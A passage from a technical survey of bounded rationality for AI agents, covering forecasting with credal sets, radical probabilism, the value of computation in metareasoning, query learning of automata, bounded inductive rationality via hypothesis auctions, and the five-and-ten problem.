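Kosoy rescales the distance between forecasts after every observation so that the near future always counts. Without rescaling, any two forecasts that fit the same long past would look nearly identical over the whole sequence, so convergence would be trivial. In the paired-bits example, a disagreement about the next observation counts twice as much as one about the observation after that. This weighting makes the guarantee weaker than the classical one for a Bayesian with a true hypothesis, whose forecasts eventually become reliable about the distant future as well.

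The proof assigns gamblers to every model. Suppose the observations have three possible values and the model gives each a probability of at least 0.1, as with a sensor that malfunctions three times in ten and then reports a value at random. If the forecast gives one value a probability of only 0.04, a gambler can pay 0.04 for a bet that is worth at least 0.10 if the model is true. In general, whenever a forecast lies outside a convex set, some plane separates the two, and the plane determines a bet that is favourable under every distribution in the set. The forecaster uses a fixed-point theorem to choose a forecast at which the gamblers as a group make no profit. A gambler whose model is true would win without limit if the forecast stayed away from the model, so the forecast has to approach it.

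The theorem holds even if an adversary with full knowledge of the forecasts picks the true distribution from within $M$. This gives the forecaster a guarantee that a Bayesian facing a troll lacks. The adversary can make the first bit of every pair as hard to predict as it likes, but it cannot stop the forecaster from learning that the second bit repeats the first.

For an agent with a computer, the observations could be the outputs of a list of programs in which every second program repeats the output of the one before. In the betting example, an agent that has learned this runs only the first program of each pair and so pays half as many fees. But the agent can't tell from the theorem when it has learned enough to stop checking. Kosoy proves convergence without a rate and doesn't account for how much computation is needed, so two of her objections to logical induction apply here too. The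 forecaster also takes no actions and doesn't choose which program comes next. Kosoy later said she wasn't sure how much this kind of forecasting matters for reinforcement learning, where an agent can simply choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome.

### Beliefs that shift without an observation

The prices of a logical inductor change from day to day, and often no single theorem accounts for the change. A strict Bayesian would see this as a fault, because they hold that an agent should change its beliefs only by conditioning on a definite statement it has learned. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey rejected this requirement and called his position radical probabilism. His best-known example is a person who sees a piece of cloth by candlelight and becomes fairly confident that it is green. The person has good reason to change their beliefs, but may not be able to name any statement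 that they learned.

Jeffrey offered a rule for spreading such a change to other beliefs. If experience directly alters the probabilities of some exclusive and exhaustive possibilities $e_1, e_2, \dots$, such as the colours the cloth might have, then for any other statement $h$

$$P_{\text{new}}(h) = \sum_i P_{\text{old}}(h \mid e_i)\, P_{\text{new}}(e_i).$$

Bayes' rule is the special case in which one possibility gets probability 1. Where the new probabilities come from, the rule doesn't say.

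These shifts must still obey some constraints. If the agent expected its credence in a statement to be higher tomorrow, someone could buy bets from it today and sell them back at the higher price. Its credence today therefore has to equal its expected credence tomorrow, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version of this for logical inductors. Demski thinks such constraints are most of what rationality requires of changing beliefs. He wants to be able to call it rational when a person sleeps on a problem and wakes up with a different and firmer view, without having to invent a piece of evidence for the change.

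He at first thought that Turing reinforcement learning didn't address radical probabilism at all, since Kosoy's agent has a fixed update rule. Kosoy replied that such shifts are equivalent to updates on "secret evidence", and that her agent has a source of it. Suppose the agent thinks that a lamp follows program P nine days in ten, and that P outputs 1 on today's number with probability 0.6. Its credence that the lamp will light is

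$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58.$$

During the night the agent runs P. If the output is 1, its credence in the lamp rises to 0.90; otherwise it falls to 0.10. An observer who sees only the external interface can't tell what caused the change, but would find that the new credences average 0.58, as Jeffrey's position requires.

Demski accepts that one can always picture a radical probabilist as a Bayesian with a hidden channel of this sort. He would still prefer a theory that doesn't specify what the channel carries, so that it covers every reasonable way of changing one's mind through thought, including ways nobody has described. Kosoy's version has a practical advantage for building an agent, because the designer can inspect the programs the agent ran and check whether their outputs justified the change. A theory that only requires the shifts to average out would also permit an agent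 that changes its credence based on a coin toss.

The two approaches might eventually be combined. Demski notes that a market can have a lower price at which it buys a share and a higher one at which it sells, instead of a single price. The gap resembles the range of expected values that a credal set allows. In the earlier example where the lamp follows either program A or program B, an agent that knows nothing about A would buy a bet on the lamp for up to its guaranteed value of 0.25 and sell one only for 1 or more. Running A would close the gap. Neither Demski nor Kosoy has a formalism in which such a gap changes through thought alone and still obeys the constraints of a logical inductor.

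## Deciding which computations to run

Unlike a logical inductor, a metacognitive agent chooses what to compute. Its time is limited, so it must judge which programs are worth running before it has seen their results.

### The value of a computation

Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, treated this as a decision like any other. Their game-playing program chose each step of its search by estimating how useful the step would be for choosing a move. Researchers now call the approach rational metareasoning, because the agent reasons about its own reasoning. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to select computations*, restate the central definition. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision if the agent performs it and then continues optimally, minus the cost of all the computing this involves. (Horvitz,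 Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, defined a similar "expected value of computation" and applied it to medicine.)

In the betting example there is only one computation to consider. Let $p$ be the agent's credence that the program outputs 1. Without a run, the agent takes whichever is larger, $p$ or the safe 0.5. With a run, it gets 1 with probability $p$ and 0.5 otherwise, less the fee. The value of running the program is therefore

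$$V(p) = p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) - 0.05 - \max\left(p, \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

For $p$ below 0.5 this equals $p/2 - 0.05$, which is positive when $p$ is above 0.1. For $p$ above 0.5 it equals $(1-p)/2 - 0.05$, which is positive when $p$ is below 0.9. So the agent should run the program when its credence is between 0.1 and 0.9. The value peaks at 0.20 when the credence is 0.5. If the fee were above 0.25, the agent should not run the program at any credence.

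The cutoffs depend on how often the output would change the agent's choice. At a credence of 0.95, the agent would bet without running the computation. Running it would prevent a bad bet one time in twenty. Avoiding a bad bet is worth 0.5, so the average gain is 0.025, half the 0.05 penalty for the run.

An agent that skips this calculation and runs whichever program it is least sure about can choose badly. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) gives an example in which an agent must guess two bits. The first is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the penalty for a wrong guess is, say, 0.01. The second is 1 with probability 0.1, and the penalty is 1. Computing the first bit yields more information (1 bit against 0.47), but it saves only 0.005 on average, whereas computing the second saves 0.1. Reducing the penalty on the first bit can make the value of the most informative computation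 an arbitrarily small fraction of the value of the best one.

A computation's information and value coincide in one case, when the agent's whole task is to state probabilities and a logarithmic rule scores them. Otherwise, the information gives only an upper limit on the value. If a computation yields $I$ nats of information about whatever determines the loss (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the worst possible decision loses $L$, then the computation can improve the decision by at most $L\sqrt{I/2}$. For the betting example at a credence of 0.5, this limit is 0.29, and the true gain before the fee is 0.25.

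### When one run is not enough

Now suppose the bet pays 1 if two programs, A and B, give the same output. The safe option is still worth 0.5, and each run still costs 0.05. The agent assigns a credence of one half to each of a program's two possible outputs, and treats the outputs of A and B as independent.

Without any runs the agent expects 0.50. If it runs only A, the chance that B agrees is still one half, so it has paid 0.05 for nothing and expects 0.45. If it runs both, it bets when they agree and takes the safe option when they don't, and expects

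$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 - 0.10 = 0.65.$$

An agent that looks one step ahead values each run as if it had to decide immediately afterwards. It compares 0.45 for running one program with 0.50 for running none, so it never starts. The designer could fix this case by listing "run A and B" as a single computation with a penalty of 0.10, but with 30 programs there are more than a billion such combinations.

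Russell and Wefald showed that the one-step assumption does not hold in general, but they still used it in their work. Their program for the board game Othello soundly beat alpha-beta search, the standard method, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way.

Looking one step ahead is optimal when each computation improves the decision by less than the one before. Some practical problems seem to have this property. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) reports experiments in which three AI models repeatedly revised their own output. The gains shrank from round to round, while the cost grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper proves that under such conditions a single threshold determines when the system should stop, however many rounds remain. In *Cognitive Friction* (2026), an agent under severe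 time pressure chose which sources to query. Looking one step further ahead did not change its results over 200 runs, because the next query was never worth the delay. In the bet on A and B, however, the gains grow, since the first run adds nothing and the second adds 0.25.

### Choosing computations as a decision process

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) formalizes the general problem as a metalevel decision problem. This is a Markov decision process in which each state is the agent's beliefs, or equivalently the list of results it has seen so far. In each state the agent either performs another computation or stops. Each computation subtracts $c$ from the agent's reward and, depending on its result, moves the agent to a new state. The probability of each result is the one the agent itself assigns to it. When the agent stops, it takes the action with the highest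 expected reward under its current beliefs and receives that expected reward.

Working backwards from the end solves the bet on A and B:

| Outputs seen so far | Reward expected from stopping | Reward expected from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 if they agree, 0.50 if not | No programs left |
| One | 0.50 | 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65 |

The first run is worthwhile because it leads to a state in which the second run is valuable, a benefit the one-step rule can't account for.

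Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule chooses to run another computation, the optimal policy does too. An agent that follows the rule may therefore stop too early, but never too late. If the rule would stop in a given state and in every state that could follow, stopping there is optimal.

They also limit how long an optimal agent thinks. The expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by $c$, where perfect information means knowing how every action would turn out. For the bet on A and B, the limit is 0.25/0.05 = 5, and the agent needs two. A stronger limit applies when the agent chooses between an option of known value $\lambda$ and an action whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The optimal policy then never runs more than $\lambda(1-\lambda)/c - 3$ simulations of the action. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $c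 = 0.01$, the maximum is 22. Because of this limit, a computer can find the optimal policy in time proportional to $1/c^2$.

In other problems, only the average amount of computation is limited. Suppose that one option succeeds half the time and another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. Each simulation of the second option reduces the agent's payoff by, say, 0.006. The optimal policy then keeps simulating as long as the numbers of successes and failures differ by at most one. Whenever the numbers are equal, the agent has the same beliefs as at the start, so if simulating was optimal then, it still is. Two more simulations make the numbers equal again with probability 4/9. (Hay and colleagues give this as 1/3, apparently by a slip that doesn't affect the argument.) The agent runs 3.6 simulations on average, but about one time in 130 they reduce its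 payoff by more than 0.083, the expected gain from perfect information.

### Why choosing simulations is not a bandit problem

Programs that play the board game Go often choose moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many partly random continuations of the game. UCT, a popular rule for choosing what to simulate next, comes from bandit theory. At each position, it scores every move by adding the move's average result so far to a bonus that is larger for moves tried less often, then picks the move with the highest score.

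Hay and colleagues argue that choosing which moves to simulate isn't a bandit problem. A player who chooses a bad lever gets less reward, but simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so a bandit rule spends too few simulations on moves with low estimates. The rule also doesn't determine when to stop simulating, because bandit theory assumes that the player goes on forever.

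The mathematics differs too. In a standard bandit problem with independent machines and discounted rewards, the best policy gives each machine a score based on its own record alone and plays the machine with the highest score. No such scores exist for computations in general. In a counterexample from Hay and colleagues, option 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and option 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75, all with probability one half. Finding out the worth of either costs 0.2. There is also a third option of known worth, and solving the problem for two values of it gives these expected rewards:

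| Worth of the known option | Stop now | Check option 1 first | Check option 2 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.20 |

The agent should check option 1 first in one case and option 2 first in the other, although it knows exactly the same about both.

Since the optimal policy is usually too hard to find, Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered" policy, which considers any number of further computations but only about one action at a time. They tested it on problems with 25 actions of unknown success rate, over 1,000 trials at a wide range of penalties per computation. It did significantly better than all the other policies tested, including the one-step rule and versions of UCB1, the bandit rule behind UCT. The one-step rule did badly when the penalty was small, because it soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice.

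For Go, they modified a strong program called Pachi. Their version chose simulations by their estimated value at the current position and used UCT at all later positions. It also stopped early when no simulation seemed worth running, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a 9×9 board with 10,000 simulations per move, it beat the UCT version in 64% of games, in an experiment with 1,000 repetitions. The advantage was largest at intermediate numbers of simulations. With few simulations, stopping early led to poor moves, and with many, the saved simulations improved later moves only slightly. The result supports the approach but doesn't fully test it, because the opponent was not Pachi's strongest engine and the theory covered only the first step of each simulation.

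Tuisov explains why UCT nevertheless works as well as it does. He starts from the value of a simulation for the final choice of move. He then replaces the simulation's effect on that choice with its effect on the choice at the current position in the tree, and replaces expected improvement with an optimistic estimate of each move's value, which gives UCT. The approximation takes little compute, but it ignores how likely a local discovery is to affect the final move. Tuisov derives weighted A*, a family of methods for finding short paths, in a similar way, but this derivation works only if all computations use the same amount of resources and the errors in the estimated distances all have the same distribution.

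### Learning which computations to select

Instead of deriving a rule for each problem, an agent could learn one from practice. Callaway and colleagues start from the observation that the gain from the best series of computations must lie somewhere between the gain from one computation and the gain from perfect information. Their method, Bayesian metalevel policy search, estimates the value of a computation as

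$$w_1 \cdot \text{VOI}_1 + w_2 \cdot \text{VPI} + w_3 \cdot \text{VPI}_{\text{sub}} - w_4 \cdot \text{cost}.$$

$\text{VOI}_1$ is the gain from doing this computation and then deciding immediately, and VPI is the gain from perfect information. $\text{VPI}_{\text{sub}}$ is the gain from perfect information about only the unknowns this computation helps settle. The weights on these three gains add up to 1. The weight on cost is at least 1, to account for the cost of later computations. The method tests different weights on simulated problems and keeps those that earn the most reward.

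In the bet on A and B, $\text{VOI}_1$ is 0 at the start and VPI is 0.25. If each has a weight of one half and cost has a weight of 1, the estimate for the first run is 0.125 − 0.05 = 0.075. That is half the true value of 0.15, but it is positive, so the agent does the run.

Callaway and colleagues first tested the method on deciding when to stop gathering evidence for a yes-or-no prediction. It came within 5.2% of the optimal policy at every cost, and did 20% better on average than looking one step ahead. In a second task the agent chose among two to five options after up to 24 simulations. In a third it planned a route through a branching tree, where each computation revealed the reward at one location. The table gives average reward minus the cost of computing, per step of the route in the third task:

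| Method | Choosing an option | Planning a route |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 0.660 | Too slow to compute for larger trees |
| Blinkered policy | 0.656 | 0.368 (adapted to trees) |
| Learned weights | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| One step ahead | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Deep Q-network | 0.58 | Not tested |
| Compute as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

The deep Q-network, a standard reinforcement learner, did worse than the learned weights even though it had trained on more than 200,000 simulated problems, over five times as many as were used to learn the weights. The learned weights did better because there were only a few of them to learn. On the small trees where the optimal policy could be computed, they achieved 98.4% of that policy's reward.

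The last test used an emergency manager who has 24 hours to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Evacuating a city costs 1, and failing to evacuate one that the tornado hits hard costs 20. Before any simulation, each city has a 0.1 chance of a serious hit, so not evacuating has an expected cost of 2 and the manager would evacuate. One reassuring simulation lowers the chance to 0.05 and the expected cost to 1, the same as evacuating, so a single simulation has no value. Two reassuring simulations lower the expected cost to 0.67. Both are reassuring with probability 0.855, so the pair has a value of about 0.28.

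The learned method took at most a few milliseconds to choose a simulation, while each simulation took at least 15 minutes. The method made better decisions than spreading simulations evenly over the cities, for both 10 and 30 cities and for every simulation time Callaway and colleagues tried. But spreading them evenly is a weak baseline, and the comparison leaves out training time. The time needed to compute VPI exactly also grows exponentially with the number of unknowns.

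Working out how much perfect information could be worth is also hard when the rewards aren't known in advance. Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *What You Earn from What You Learn*, study the largest factor by which it could multiply an agent's expected reward, across all non-negative rewards. For an agent that forgets nothing, this factor is always a whole number. For a bet on a single program, the factor is 2, so knowing the output can at most double the expected reward, whatever the prizes. The researchers prove that, for larger problems, deciding whether the factor reaches a given number is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast general method. The problem becomes tractable if the agent can never confuse more than a few situations with one another.

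For a metacognitive agent, the more serious limitation is that all these methods assume an accurate model of what each computation is likely to return. In the betting example, an agent with a credence of 0.95 bets without running the program. If only half of the programs output 1, it earns 0.50 a round, whereas running each program first would earn 0.70. This agent will at least notice its losses, but one with a mistaken credence of 0.05 always takes the safe option and so learns nothing about what the programs output.

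### Runs that pay off in later decisions

The rule of running programs only at credences between 0.1 and 0.9 applies to a single round. Suppose the agent meets a new family of programs that all have the same output, and it has credence 0.05 that this output is 1. For one round, a run gains 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 on average, less than the fee of 0.05. But if the agent expects to face ten programs from this family, one run informs all ten decisions and gains 0.25 on average, more than the fee. The agent could also learn the output by betting on the first program, but it would give up 0.45 of expected reward.

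Much of the theory of metareasoning leaves out this kind of benefit. Tuisov explicitly considers only computations that serve one final decision, and most of the models above have the same structure. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) studies a case closer to Kosoy's agent, in which the learner can use resources to gain access to a new family of hypotheses and the benefit builds up over the remaining rounds. Kosoy's agent does something similar when it spends 125 hours running the slow program $P_1$ to find the fast one. No single day's bet would justify that much computation. To value the search, the agent has to estimate how often it will meet the lamp again and how likely the search is to succeed.

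### The regress of deliberation

Deciding whether a program is worth running also takes computation. *I Don't Want to Think about it Now* (2011) acknowledges this problem in its own theory of costly computation. The theory assumes that the agent has a probability for events such as a program halting within 10,000 steps, but finding that probability takes computing time too. The agent would then have to decide whether that calculation is worth doing, and so on without end. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) concludes that metareasoning can't fully account for rationality under limited resources, because it replaces one intractable problem with another that is often harder.

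The betting example suggests that the regress does limited damage. An agent that runs every program without deliberating first loses only the fee of 0.05 a round. Deliberating can therefore save at most 0.05 a round, and if it costs more than that, the agent should skip it. The same holds one level up, where thinking about whether to deliberate can save at most the cost of deliberating. As long as each level takes much less computation than the one below, an agent loses little by stopping after one or two levels and using a crude rule. The regress is a serious problem only when deciding what to compute takes about as much computation as running it.

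*Defeasible Decisions* accepts this kind of compromise and allows the highest level of reasoning to be suboptimal. According to *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021), the economist Barton Lipman instead investigated in 1991 whether the sequence of decisions about decisions converges to a fixed point, at which a further level would change nothing. Callaway's method does most of the work in training, before the agent faces any real decision, so that the agent then only has to evaluate a quick formula.

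In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) change what the theory optimizes. They argue that no agent can choose the best computation every time, because choosing also takes time. They instead look for the program that does best over the agent's whole life, out of all those that can run on a given machine, and call it bounded-optimal. A bounded-optimal program may waste some computation in particular cases, if every program that avoided the waste would do worse overall. They compare this to the move in ethics from judging single acts to judging general rules.

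This ends the regress for the agent, since it just runs its program. The designer still has to find the program, but only once. Russell and Subramanian show how to find it for a simple class of machines and illustrate the results with an automated mail-sorting facility. Kosoy similarly judges a whole policy by its regret, but leaves open how the agent should choose its programs.

It sometimes helps to spend more computation at the top level, because a bad decision about what to do next on a long task can waste far more computation than the decision itself takes. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) compares two AI agents with the same models and the same budget on long tasks. One made its planning decisions while doing the work, and the other made them in a separate process with several steps and its own tools. The agent with the separate process did better in every matched comparison, and its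 lead grew with the budget.

### Learning by queries

A more specific theory of which programs to run applies to an agent learning a whole family of them. In the 1980s the computer scientist Dana Angluin studied how to identify an unknown finite automaton using two kinds of query. The learner can run the unknown automaton on a chosen input, or propose an automaton to a teacher, who either confirms that it is correct or gives a counterexample, an input on which the proposed and unknown automata differ.

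Take programs that start from 0 and follow a list of instructions, each either "keep" or "flip". The output depends only on whether the number of flips is even or odd, so an automaton with two states can predict it. A learner who doesn't know this could proceed as follows:

| Query | Answer | What the learner concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Run the empty list | 0 | Perhaps there is one state, with output 0 |
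| Propose that automaton | Wrong: "flip" gives 1 | A flip leads to a second state |
| Run "keep" | 0 | "Keep" stays in the first state |
| Run "flip, flip" | 0 | A flip from the second state leads back to the first |
| Run "flip, keep" | 1 | "Keep" stays in the second state |
| Propose the two-state automaton | Correct | Nothing is left to learn |

After four runs and two proposals, the learner can predict the output of every such program, including the roughly one million with exactly 20 instructions. In a larger automaton, several states may have the same output. The learner tells two such states apart by adding the same instructions to the inputs that lead to them and checking whether the outputs then differ.

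Runs alone would not be enough in general. Consider an automaton that outputs 1 for a single secret list of 20 instructions and 0 for everything else. It has only 22 states, but a learner without a teacher may need about a million runs to find the secret list. The first counterexample reveals it at once. With both kinds of query, known algorithms find the correct automaton after a number of queries that is polynomial in the number of states of the smallest correct automaton. Every counterexample exposes at least one state that the learner's guess was missing, so the number of proposals can't exceed the number of states. (Very long counterexamples take more runs to analyse.)

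A metacognitive agent has no teacher, but *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes several situations in which it could still obtain counterexamples. If the programs it will face come from a known distribution, it can test its guess on random draws. If the guess is wrong for more than 1% of programs, the chance that 500 random tests all miss the error is below 0.7%. The agent would probably never discover the secret list this way, but it would also hardly ever encounter that list.

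If the agent has to predict the outputs of one program after another, it can use its current guess of the automaton until it makes a mistake. Each mistake is a counterexample to that guess, so the total number of mistakes is polynomial in the size of the automaton. This assumes that the agent learns the right answer after each prediction, but in the betting example it learns the answer only when it bets. If it wrongly predicts a 0, it takes the safe option and never finds out that the output was 1.

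Kosoy's real aim is planning, where the agent needs to know about programs only as far as they affect its reward. She suggests that a hypothesis about computations could simplify the agent's prior over worlds enough to make finding the best plan feasible. If the plan earned less under the true prior than the hypothesis predicted, there might be a way to turn the shortfall into a counterexample. She initially assumes that the agent can sample efficiently from the prior. Whether such a method works is an open question.

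The betting example points to a difficulty for this kind of agent. If it wrongly expects a program to output 0, it takes the safe 0.5 and receives exactly the reward expected under its hypothesis. It sees no shortfall, although it misses another 0.5 every time. The agent would therefore have to test some programs even when nothing has gone wrong. If it ran one in ten of the programs it expects to output 0, the deduction from its reward would average 0.005 per such program, compared with 0.05 if it ran them all.

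## Choosing actions whose payoff depends on a computation

Agents need to test some options that look unpromising, whether they are choosing programs or anything else. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) makes this testing part of its definition of a rational agent. The definition doesn't use probabilities or the rewards of options the agent didn't take, and an agent with limited computing power can satisfy it.

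### Bounded inductive rationality

The agent faces an endless sequence of decisions. Each time, it sees a finite set of options, chooses one and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It tries to do well only in the current decision, whatever the effect on later ones.

One of the paper's examples resembles Savage's puzzle about betting on a remote digit of π. One option pays the value of the $10^{100}$-th binary digit, and the other pays 0.6 for certain. If such digits are as unpredictable as coin tosses, taking the 0.6 is sensible. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's theory gives that answer, but only for an agent that has faced many such bets. It doesn't determine the right odds for a single unproved conjecture.

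In each round $t$ the agent also states an estimate $e_t$ of the reward it is about to receive. A hypothesis likewise outputs a recommended option and a promised reward $h_t$. "Take the safe option, which gives a reward of 0.5" is a hypothesis. The designer chooses which hypotheses the agent must consider, such as all programs that run within some time limit.

The criterion has two parts. First, the agent must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run:

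$$\limsup_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} (e_t - r_t) \le 0,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward it actually received. The second part applies when a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate, so that $h_t > e_t$. The agent is then said to reject the hypothesis in that round. It may reject any hypothesis finitely often without a reason. To reject one infinitely often, it needs a set $M$ of test rounds, in which it took the option the hypothesis recommended, and the hypothesis must have done badly in them. Specifically, its record

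$$\sum_{t \in M,\; t \le T} (r_t - h_t)$$

has to go to minus infinity as $T$ runs through the rounds of rejection. An agent that meets both conditions for every hypothesis in the set is a bounded rational inductive agent.

Each condition is easy to meet alone, but together they constrain what the agent earns. An agent can avoid overestimating by always estimating 0, or avoid rejecting any hypothesis by always estimating 1. In the betting example, consider the hypothesis "take the safe option and promise 0.5". The safe option always pays 0.5, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0 however the agent tests it. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely often, which means the agent's estimates must eventually stay at 0.5 or above. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must earn at least 0.5 on average.

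Another hypothesis could recommend running the program before choosing, and promise 0.74. If six in ten programs output 1 with no usable pattern, this option earns 0.75 on average, so the hypothesis's record rises by about 0.01 per test. The agent's estimates and average earnings then have to reach 0.74. Hypotheses that promise 0.749, 0.7499 and so on raise both to 0.75.

### An auction among hypotheses

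Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent. It keeps an account for every hypothesis and holds an auction before each decision. Each hypothesis bids the smaller of its wealth and the reward it promises. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance in each round. Each hypothesis's allowances must add up to infinity over time, but the total the agent hands out to all hypotheses per round, averaged over rounds, must go to zero.

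Suppose only two hypotheses compete in the betting example. "Run the program first, then choose" promises 0.70. "Bet unseen" promises 0.90, although the bet is worth only 0.60 on average. Both start with a wealth of 0.80 and get an allowance of $0.10/n$ in round $n$.

| Round | Winner and bid | Output | Reward | Wealth of "run first" | Wealth of "bet unseen" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 0.80 | 0.80 |
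| 1 | Bet unseen, 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 2 | Run first, 0.70 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.20 | 0.15 |
| 3 | Run first, 0.70 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| 4 | Run first, 0.70 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.26 | 0.21 |

In the first round, "bet unseen" has less wealth than it promises, so it bids everything it has. After it loses, its only income is its allowance, and its wealth doesn't rise above 0.70, the level it needs to win another test, until round 617. If it loses that bet too, the next test comes at about round 676,000. It gets infinitely many tests, as the criterion requires, but the share of rounds they take up shrinks toward zero.

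The accounts ensure that the construction meets both conditions. A hypothesis can never bid more than its wealth, so no account falls below zero, and the agent's total overestimation can't exceed the starting wealth plus the allowances it has handed out. This bound, averaged over the rounds, goes to zero. A hypothesis that the agent keeps rejecting must have too little wealth to back its promises. Since its total allowance is infinite, it must have lost an unlimited amount in its tests.

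With infinitely many hypotheses, the agent can add them gradually and track only finitely many at a time. It then needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses, by a factor that can grow as slowly as the designer likes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this extra time is necessary. If a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, it could always recommend an option the agent doesn't choose and predict a reward of 1 for it. The agent would keep rejecting the hypothesis without ever testing it.

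Promises keep the agent from favoring a policy just because it was tested in rounds with high rewards. Suppose the agent chooses between rewards of 0.2 and 0.4 in odd rounds and between 0.6 and 0.9 in even ones. If it tests "take the larger" only in odd rounds and "take the smaller" only in even ones, the better policy averages 0.4 and the worse one 0.6, so an agent that followed the policy with the highest average would pick the worse one. With promises, the agent instead compares each reward with what the policy promised for that round. "Take the larger" promises 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.9 in even ones, and always earns what it promises, so it can't be rejected forever.

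### Results for programs, random payoffs and games

The first theorem about earnings covers options with a guaranteed value. If every round has an option that pays at least $L_t$ whenever the agent takes it, and the hypotheses have enough computing power to find that option and calculate $L_t$, then in the long run the agent's average reward is at least the average of $L_t$. So nobody can keep extracting money from the agent by offering worse deals alongside the guaranteed one.

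A second theorem is about payoffs that a computation determines but the agent can't predict. Suppose an option's payoffs have means $\mu_t$, in the sense that the agent can't pick out in advance an infinite set of rounds in which the average payoff differs from the average of $\mu_t$. Then the agent earns at least the average of $\mu_t$ in the long run. So it learns to treat a payoff that depends on a remote digit of π, or on a program with no usable pattern, as a lottery ticket with the corresponding odds. Logical inductors have a similar property for their prices, but this theorem gives a guarantee about reward, which Kosoy found that logical induction lacks.

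The criterion still doesn't limit how slowly an agent learns, so an agent could behave absurdly for the first billion rounds and still meet it. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this weakness so that their construction can work for any set of hypotheses a computer can list. Bounded-optimal programs, as Russell and Subramanian define them, do well from the start but are generally hard to find. It is also unknown whether a stronger criterion would make the agent's estimates coherent in the way a logical inductor's prices are.

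The third theorem describes two such agents that play the same game against each other in every round. For example, in one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 0.75 if both cooperate and 0.25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. Each agent will average at least 0.25 in the long run, because defecting guarantees that much. For any pattern of play that gives both players more than their guaranteed amount, some pair of bounded rational inductive agents converges to a pattern arbitrarily close to it. Some pairs therefore end up cooperating in nearly every round, even though each agent aims only for reward in the current round.

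In the proof, the agents sustain this by both cooperating in 98% of rounds and always estimating 0.70. In the remaining 2%, one agent tests the hypotheses that predict more than 0.70 while the other defects. Each test of "defect and get 1" therefore yields only 0.25, and that hypothesis's record falls without limit. The criterion guarantees a hypothesis infinitely many tests, but those tests can fall in unrepresentative rounds. The two agents also share a schedule for cooperating and testing. The theorem shows that such pairs exist, but it gives no reason to expect that two agents from different designers would come to cooperate. It equally allows pairs that earn barely more than 0.25.

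### The five-and-ten problem

In a game between agents that can predict each other, one agent's reward depends on what the other computes about it. The agent may then have beliefs about its own choice, which is also a computation. Such beliefs cause problems even without a second agent. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with an agent that can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill and wants as much money as possible.

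Suppose the agent knows its own code well enough to be certain that it will take the ten. To evaluate the five, it would have to calculate what to expect given that it takes the five. But that condition has probability 0, so the formula for conditional probability gives $0/0$. An agent that reasons by proof may even take the five.

Demski and Garrabrant's agent searches for a long time for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the five I get $x$, and if I take the ten I get $y$". If it finds one with $x > y$, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. The world simply pays out the chosen bill. Let $S$ be the sentence "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". The argument then runs as follows:

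1. Suppose that $S$ is provable. With enough time, the agent finds the proof.
2. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the five and gets 5. The first half of $S$ is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the ten. In logic, an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true, so the second half of $S$ is true as well.
4. Hence, if $S$ is provable, $S$ is true. The agent's own proof system can establish this.
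5. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that a system which can prove "if $S$ is provable, then $S$ is true" can also prove $S$.

So the agent finds a proof of $S$ and takes the five. Its belief that the ten would have paid nothing is logically correct, but only because it didn't take the ten, and further thought won't reveal a mistake.

The example depends on the agent's rule for using proofs. If the agent searched for short proofs first and took whichever option came out better, it would take the ten here, because "the ten pays 10" has a very short proof. But if somebody replaced the world's code with an equivalent program that is harder to analyse, the misleading proof could become the shortest one. Limited computing power doesn't reliably protect an agent either. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of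 Löb's theorem for reasoners with bounded resources.

A little uncertainty about its own action doesn't reliably help the agent either. Suppose it takes the left path unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. It then expects going right to end badly, because a damaged agent would do other foolish things. If it always goes left for that reason, it learns nothing about the right path.

### Forced exploration and its cost

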